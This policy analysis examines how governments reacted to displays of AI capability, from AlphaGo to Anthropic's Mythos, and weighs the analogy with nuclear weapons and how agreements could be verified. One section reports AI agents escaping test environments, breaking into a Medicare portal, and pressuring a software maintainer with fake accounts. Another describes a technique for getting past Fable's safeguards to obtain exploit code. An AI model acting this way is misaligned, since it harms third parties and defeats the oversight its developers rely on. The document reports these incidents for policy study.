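Four AI systems have startled governments over the past decade: AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Mythos. None of the companies that built them was mainly trying to bring about restraint, and only Anthropic presented its system as a danger. These cases are therefore better evidence on whether a display influences leaders and in which direction (premises 1 and 2 of the demonstration argument) than on what a display designed to win an agreement might achieve.

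### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had thought a program was about ten years away from beating a top professional. DeepMind held the match in public in Seoul and says more than 200 million people watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. Chinese censors barred live broadcasts, so most people in China heard the result without seeing the games.

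Within two days of Lee's defeat, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) for AI research over five years. According to *Nature*, she said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The government seems to have been preparing some of the plan already, so the match probably affected the plan's timing and size more than whether there was one.

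China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on July 20, 2017, eight weeks after the Wuzhen games. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had been a kind of Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularized the comparison.

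The Wuzhen games came too late to have caused the plan. The premier had already named AI a priority in his annual report to the legislature that March, and the government had issued a three-year AI program in May 2016. Chinese planners had also read two reports on AI that the Obama White House published in October 2016, which suggested that the United States was developing a national strategy. AlphaGo's victory over Lee was probably one of several influences, and it may have mattered most because officials could cite it when they asked for money.

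Both governments chose to speed up AI development. The Chinese plan called for laws, ethical rules and ways to assess the safety of AI by 2025, but most of it was about catching up and then leading. This is only weak evidence against premise 2, because AlphaGo showed that AI was powerful without showing that it could hurt anyone, which gave leaders little reason to consider restraint.

### ChatGPT and the measures of 2023

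OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next year, governments did more about AI than they ever had before.

| Date (2023) | Measure | What it required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 31 | Italy's data protection authority blocks ChatGPT | OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data and check users' ages; the service returned on April 28 |
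| July 21 | Seven American companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Tests for dangers before release |
| August 15 | China's rules on public generative AI services take effect | Security assessments, registration and control of what the models say |
| October 30 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Reports on safety tests from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
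| November 1–2 | Britain hosts a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park | Nothing binding, though 28 countries and the EU recognize a potential for catastrophic harm |
| December 8 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Testing and risk reduction for the largest general-purpose models |

This met the report's definition of a political reckoning. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which few people would have predicted a year earlier. But the measures mostly concerned testing, reporting and content, and none stopped a company from training a larger model. Biden's reporting threshold was higher than the computing power anyone was known to have used to train a model.

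Some leaders had private demonstrations. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard how AI could clone a voice. Reed said a new *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, had added to Biden's worries. In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing that May by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. The senators were impressed, and several spoke in favor of an agency to license AI models, but Congress passed no law to create one.

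The release of ChatGPT was only one cause of this activity. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Chinese regulators approved rules on AI-generated media shortly before ChatGPT came out. Written warnings also played a part. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers had published similar warnings for years with little effect on governments. ChatGPT probably made leaders more willing to listen, which fits a weaker version of premise 1, in which a display works by getting people to pay attention to warnings.

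Governments competed during the same months. Britain promised about £900 million for a supercomputer. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect European companies that hoped to build such models.

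The American part of the response lasted less than 15 months, until Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to do so during the campaign, so the policy's end did not depend on any change in AI.

### DeepSeek and the talk of a Sputnik moment

On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 used less than $6 million of computing. Many people took this as the full cost, although DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Like Sputnik, R1 was a real achievement that led people to an exaggerated conclusion.

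The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on January 26. The next day Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump said the release was a wake-up call for American industry, which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win."

Much of what the United States did next had already begun. On January 21, 2025, Trump had appeared with leaders of the companies behind Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. On January 23 he had given his staff 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI, which they published in July as *Winning the Race*. The talk of a race was older. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that a congressional commission on China had recommended in its 2024 report "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright,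 called the race "Manhattan Project 2".

DeepSeek may have had more effect on trade policy. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, but it relented that summer. Some other governments restricted DeepSeek itself, citing privacy and security. Italy blocked its app, South Korea suspended downloads, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices. These restrictions applied to only one company, and none of the steps, including the chip license, addressed the danger of more capable AI in general.

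Safety also became a lower priority in diplomacy. At a summit in Paris in February, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Attributing this to DeepSeek would be a mistake, since Vance's views matched the policy Trump had campaigned on. In China, Xi Jinping called in April for self-reliance in AI and for systems to give early warning of its risks.

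The release of DeepSeek's R1 is therefore weak evidence that a display of capability causes a race. The two governments were already racing, and R1 gave each another reason to continue. Nothing comparable to NASA or the Moon landing program followed it.

### Mythos and the American measures of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic deliberately showed a dangerous AI capability. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw.

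Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. To limit what attackers could learn, it described some flaws that had already been fixed, and for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the details. Once a fix was ready, Anthropic could reveal the details, and anyone could check them against the hash to confirm that it had known about the flaw in April.

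The government reacted quickly, and then kept changing what it did.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs about it |
| Late May | The White House postpones an executive order on AI and security |
| June 2 | Trump signs a nearly identical order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
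| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to both models |
| Early July | The government lifts its restrictions on GPT-5.6 |

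Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned bank CEOs on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to be sure the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and similar models. Many of the executives were already in Washington. White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had been discussing the model with officials before announcing it, so those private discussions probably did more than the public display to bring about the meeting.

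### The June order

The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyberattacks. It requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with the government. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

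The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that it gives no power to require a license. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House postponed the order after inviting AI executives to a signing in May. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

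So Mythos changed the behavior of an administration that had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, which is evidence for premise 1. But the order doesn't limit what anyone may build. Its opening section promises to deploy the best technology rapidly and extend American dominance. Anthropic had encouraged this thinking in its April announcement, which gave the new capabilities as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". By trying to stay ahead, the government was doing part of what Anthropic had asked, so the case is not a clean test of whether leaders who are shown a danger will choose joint restraint.

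### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that detected and blocked dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it.

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

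Anthropic later learned that the government had been alarmed by a report from Amazon researchers of a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the government withdrew its most closely watched models over something people could already do with ordinary ones.

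Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion, and few other accounts are available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

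Anthropic trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and staff to help test them. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export license (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Bove called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

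Another possible explanation for the order is that officials distrusted Anthropic and were quick to believe the worst claims about Fable. The administration had been quarreling with Anthropic since the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. But the government restricted OpenAI too, which suggests that it was worried about more than one company.

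### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. On June 26 about 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

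OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department's testing center examined the model, and the government had lifted the restrictions by July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Less than three months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much text. OpenAI must have begun the work before the announcement, so it can't have learned much from Anthropic's display. But the result meant that the government could not expect to manage the danger by dealing with a single company.

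By July officials were choosing who could use new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices. A White House official denied that the government was approving releases. The reported change is relevant to premise 5, that whoever makes a display controls what follows. Anthropic controlled who could use Mythos Preview in April, but ten weeks later it could not let its own foreign employees use the successor.

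The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, when the framework was still secret, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

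Critics disagree about whether this was too much restraint or the wrong kind. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary program as involuntary in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the restriction the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear rules.

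All these measures delayed the use of particular models by a few weeks, but none slowed the training of later models. The measures resemble the American secrecy law of 1946 more than the Baruch Plan, since their purpose was to keep a capability in trusted American hands, and the June 12 order singled out foreigners.

### The bills in Congress

A change in the law would be better evidence of lasting restraint, because a president can't undo a law as easily as an executive order. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

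Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

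The power to slow the growth of capabilities would be the first real restraint in any of these cases, if Congress approved it. No one in Congress had proposed anything so strong after ChatGPT. But the proposals came after both Mythos and a series of accidents, so it is hard to say which did more to prompt them. Some lawmakers were certainly thinking about Mythos. In a June 3 letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they cited the model's abilities and complained that the Treasury's deregulation had left too few bank examiners to deal with them.

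### When AI agents acted on other people's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government only learned of the breach in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

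This was one of many incidents. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

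Even a government testing laboratory, Britain's AI Security Institute, had an accident. In July it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet connected and the model's safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said nobody was harmed.

Officials responded to these warning shots differently than they had to Mythos. The Australian government began preparing tighter rules. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover.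 Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, and that exemption may cover models that escape during a test.

In the United States, the policy group LawAI called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents because voluntary reporting had proved insufficient. The Medicare breach supports this, since Australia did not learn of it for about three months. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' uninstructed actions against third parties, which applies more directly to the agent incidents than to the hacking skills Anthropic displayed in April.

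### Whether harm moved governments more than capability

Governments responded faster to displays of AI capability than to the Medicare breach. South Korea announced its AI fund two days after AlphaGo's match, and American officials met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The Commission was still preparing its investigations almost six months after the breach.

After displays of capability, governments mostly asked how to get the technology, how to stay ahead and whom to keep it from. The incidents drew more attention to the companies' conduct, and governments asked what the companies had done wrong and whether anyone had told officials. Questions about conduct are more likely to lead to rules that apply at home as well as to foreigners.

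But this comparison is confounded by which governments were responding. Those that reacted most sharply to the incidents, in Canberra and Brussels, have no leading AI company to protect. The United States does, so it might have treated the same harm more gently. The Commission could also use the AI Act, which European lawmakers had written for other reasons and which gave it powers that took effect just before most of the incidents became public. Without that law, it might only have complained.

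The June 12 order also blurs the distinction. Officials had known since April what Mythos could do, and they tolerated that capability while it stayed with a few trusted partners. The Commerce Department imposed its controls only after it heard that ordinary users might get around Fable's safeguards, so it was reacting to the prospect of harm by outsiders.

These incidents have also done little harm so far. Nobody is known to have died, and few people outside the companies noticed most of the incidents when they happened. They don't show how governments would respond to an AI accident with visible victims like the *Lucky Dragon* fishermen after the Bravo test.

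### Calls for international rules

On July 6, 2026, British newspapers and websites reported that Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, had warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" (e.g. Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). The remark comes from her essay for Chatham House, a London think tank, on Britain's place in the new world order (Nasz Dziennik, 2026, *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI*). *The Guardian* had also published an interview with her on the subject on July 5.

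Cooper wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after the world had seen its terrible power at Hiroshima and wondered what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands. She argued that governments must not wait for a comparable event involving AI. She wanted Britain to help build a consensus on safety standards with countries including the United States and China.

Her history is too hopeful, since the talks that followed Hiroshima failed and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests came 18 years later. That arguably strengthens her case for acting early, because if even Hiroshima did not produce an agreement in time to prevent an arms race, nobody should count on a disaster to produce one for AI.

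Cooper, writing about security in general, also wanted Britain to depend less on any single ally. InternetUA's *Загроза десятиліття* (2026) discusses her remarks alongside Washington's control over access to Mythos, which it describes as a source of leverage over Europe. Allied governments had just learned from the June order that they could lose access to the most capable models overnight, so an ally could reasonably conclude that it needed its own.

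British policy has since put more weight on defense. In September, after more warnings that AI could cause human extinction, the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). A country can do that without getting anyone else's consent or limiting what companies build.

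One of those warnings came from Dario Amodei, whose company had staged the year's main display. On September 12 he called on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was onstage at a conference, and dismissed fears of runaway AI as a "hoax". He argued that slowing down would only help China (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*). By then his administration had forced one company to withdraw its best models and asked another to hold back its own. Mythos had evidently convinced his officials that AI could help criminals and foreign governments attack computers, but it had not convinced Trump that AI might escape human control or that the United States should slow down.

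In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing AI. It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

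The essay's warning about models escaping constraints sounds more like a response to the agent incidents than to Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Officials read *Qiushi* as a guide to the party's thinking, but publishing a warning there doesn't commit the government to anything. That same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, which would apply within China.

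## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Many people had compared AI with nuclear weapons before Yvette Cooper did. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs are not used to make weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sam Altman had suggested an AI counterpart to the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. Critics reply that the technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the comparison conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology.

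*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to resemble the bomb. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe a rivalry precisely. They look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan's attempt to lock in one country's advantage. They also cite the radical proposals of 1946 to get equally radical ones considered today. Differences can be useful to know about too. If inspectors can count uranium but not software, for example, governments should find that out before they copy the IAEA.

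Gibbons is more worried about how the comparison affects policy, especially when officials talk about a new Manhattan Project. She quotes an article in *Foreign Affairs* that finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of AI in nuclear weapons. But she thinks the comparison is a useful warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. She and Hatz disagree less than it seems, because Hatz is describing scholars who usually discuss the differences, while politicians who call for a Manhattan Project usually don't.

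The demonstration argument depends more on the comparison between AI and the bomb than do any of the uses of that comparison Hatz describes. The argument is a prediction that leaders who see a dangerous AI will respond with restraint, so the history of the bomb is good evidence for it only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that affect how leaders respond.

### What people can see in a display

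The explosion of an atomic bomb shows both its power and its danger, although people at Bikini could not see the radioactivity that did the worst damage. A demonstration of AI's power reveals much less about its danger. If a company shows ministers a model that finds a serious flaw in a bank's software, they learn that the model is good at hacking, but not whether it would stop when told to or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. Such a demonstration is poor evidence about loss of control, which is what worries many of the people who most want to alarm governments.

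Demonstrating that control of an AI has failed is easier than demonstrating that it will hold. One agent's escape from a test environment proves that escape is possible, but a thousand uneventful runs don't prove that it will never happen. Even after an escape, the developer can argue that the next version fixes the problem.

In February 2026 about 60 specialists discussed the comparison at a meeting in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they thought the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons were certain and fairly well understood, while those of AI were uncertain and spread across civilian and military life. They also described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so an official who watches a model do one impressive thing can't safely guess what else it can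 do. Both points weaken premise 1 of the demonstration argument, that leaders will be moved by what they see.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the long cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Nobody has seen one, and scientists know about the danger mainly from computer models. If the worst dangers of AI are also slow and indirect, a good calculation might be better evidence than any demonstration, which would count against premise 4.

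The bomb also arrived all at once, whereas AI improves in steps. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in an essay written for the Washington meeting, suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may spread more like electricity and aviation did. If so, premise 1 is weaker because people have time to get used to each improvement, and premise 4 is weaker because each model is evidence about the next one. The scientists of 1945 had nothing to show between a laboratory reactor and an explosion that could destroy a city. But gradual progress also lets a company that fails to convince a government with one model try again with the next, and diplomats can work on an agreement in the meantime.

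Panda also doubts that everyone would recognize a breakthrough quickly. After the Soviet test of 1949, American analysts disagreed about whether the radioactive debris came from a bomb or an accident. Truman seems to have doubted for years afterward that the Soviets had the bomb. A new AI model leaves no debris, so its owner could keep it secret for months. This makes part of premise 5 easier to satisfy, because the owner of an AI model has more freedom to choose when to reveal it than a country that has to test a bomb.

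### Products and their owners

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy for AI than for nuclear weapons, because leaders who want an agreement have to overcome opposition from businesses and voters as well as distrust of their rivals. When a company releases an AI model, people start using it in their work, and a government that later wants restraint has to take it away from them. No customers lost a service they relied on when the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958. Investors in AI also have a lot to lose. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion, compared with a cost of less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

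An AI model may also look harmless on the day it is released. A nuclear attack could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, but Gibbons points out that the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it on a large scale. By then it may be hard to tell which model caused the harm.

The US government owned the atomic bomb, so it could have shown the bomb, offered to give it up and signed the treaty. An AI company has a model to show, unlike Franck's committee, which had a proposal but no bomb. The company can also promise not to release the model, but it cannot bind its competitors or negotiate with China. This makes premise 5 harder to satisfy, because the company controls at most the demonstration, and a government controls the follow-up. The government may also take control of who can use the model, as the events of June 2026 showed.

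Foreign governments may see little difference between a company and its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. China could therefore take a company's demonstration as a threat from the US government, even if nobody in that government had planned it.

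Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a powerful model, with the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that power. She thinks similar worries apply to AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Those frameworks probably also depend on it, since a government that can't restrain its own companies can't credibly promise another country that they will show restraint.

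### What rivals learn

Hiroshima showed Stalin that an atomic bomb worked and gave him a reason to hurry, but he still needed years to produce the plutonium. With AI, the kind of demonstration affects what a rival gains and how much work remains much more than it did with the bomb.

| What the rival gets | How it gets it | What it still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that something is possible | Any convincing display | Find a method and train a model |
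| The method | Published research, departing staff or spies | Train a model |
| The model's answers | Ordinary access to the product | Train its own model on them |
| The model itself | Open weights or theft | Find enough chips to run it |

Simply knowing that an approach works can help other researchers decide what to pursue. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek matched it with R1 and published an account of the training. Hiding the details did not give OpenAI a long lead, but it is hard to say how much DeepSeek gained from knowing that OpenAI had succeeded, because its researchers may have been working on similar ideas already.

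Methods are hard to keep secret even when a company doesn't publish them. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Ord rejected leaving safety work until just before someone builds such a system, because rivals would be too close behind to allow much time for it.

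A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines a model as open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, but a rival doesn't need these to use the model. Publishing the weights is like handing out finished bombs rather than blueprints, because the recipient doesn't have to repeat the most expensive part of the work. The developer also can't recall or update the copies. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

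Even if a company keeps its model's weights and methods secret, another developer can distill the model by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start with, and that model learns mostly about the subjects the questions cover. The nearest equivalent in nuclear history is probably the debris that drifted abroad from bomb tests. But rival scientists could get only clues to a bomb's design from debris, while a developer can train a model directly on another model's answers.

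American AI companies have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has helped, because those developers also do their own research.

Premise 3, that the benefit of a display outweighs what it teaches rivals, is much more likely to hold for a demonstration in a closed room than for a product launch. In a closed room, officials see what the model can do, and rivals learn at most that it is possible. A launch lets rivals question the model for months, and releasing open weights gives them the model itself. People who argue for "showing" AI to the world seldom say which kind of display they mean.

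### How quickly rivals catch up

One way to measure a head start in AI is to find when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a test. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) does this for 18 tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average from the research group Epoch AI and Mozilla's own estimate, which is based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures.

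| Estimate | Delay behind the best closed models |
| --- | --- |
| Dborin, June 2026, average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, from task lengths | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Dborin found that on one popular index it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and would reach zero on December 3, 2026, if the trend continued. He didn't believe this, because the average gap across all 18 tests had hardly changed. On December 3 itself, Raschka found that the best open model was still three months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests,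 because each test suits models from a particular period. A test that has become easy for all models, for example, will show almost no gap.

These estimates also leave out unreleased models, so a company with a much stronger model in its laboratory is further ahead than estimated. But it also has rivals besides open-weight developers. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that roughly matched it on one hacking test.

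The leaders in AI seem to be a few months ahead, compared with four years for the United States in 1945. At first this makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, because a company that is four months ahead can't lose more than four months of lead. In the earlier Franck Report calculation, an agreement was worth 3 and an earlier race meant a loss d of 2, so the chance of an agreement had to be above 40%. If a short lead reduces d to 0.5, the chance only has to be above about 14%.

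But d includes more than the leader's lost lead. If a display brings in new investors and makes every company work faster, everyone has less time to make AI safe, so d could be large even if the leader had no lead to lose. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, closely matched rivals create particular risks, and spending more on safety can even increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

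A short lead also leaves little time to negotiate. The United States was still the only country with the bomb when the UN commission voted in 1946, six months after Baruch's speech. In AI, several rivals could catch up in that time. The leader would then have little to give up in exchange for their cooperation, and any agreement would have to cover all of them.

### Checking an agreement

Even leaders who want restraint need a way to tell whether others are complying. Nuclear inspectors have some advantages here. As Panda explains, only two elements are suitable for a bomb's core, and physics sets a rough minimum for how much a country needs. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its threshold. Nobody can name a comparable amount of computing that makes an AI model dangerous, because data and training methods matter too. Private companies also make and distribute AI chips around the world,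 while governments have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programs.

Chips are still the most promising thing to count. Hatz reports that researchers favor them because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. They are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little good once somebody has published a dangerous model's weights. Mauricio Baker, who has studied nuclear verification, thinks that if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance, verifying AI agreements could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled successfully. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, agrees with critics that AI has no reliable verification tools, and argues that nuclear experts should help build them.

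Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a certain amount of computing. Both could continue training without being surprised by the other's large runs. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centers would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. A joint technical body would compare these records with inventories of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Data centers and their power supplies are hard to hide, and future chips might be able to prove how they had been used without revealing the details of the training.

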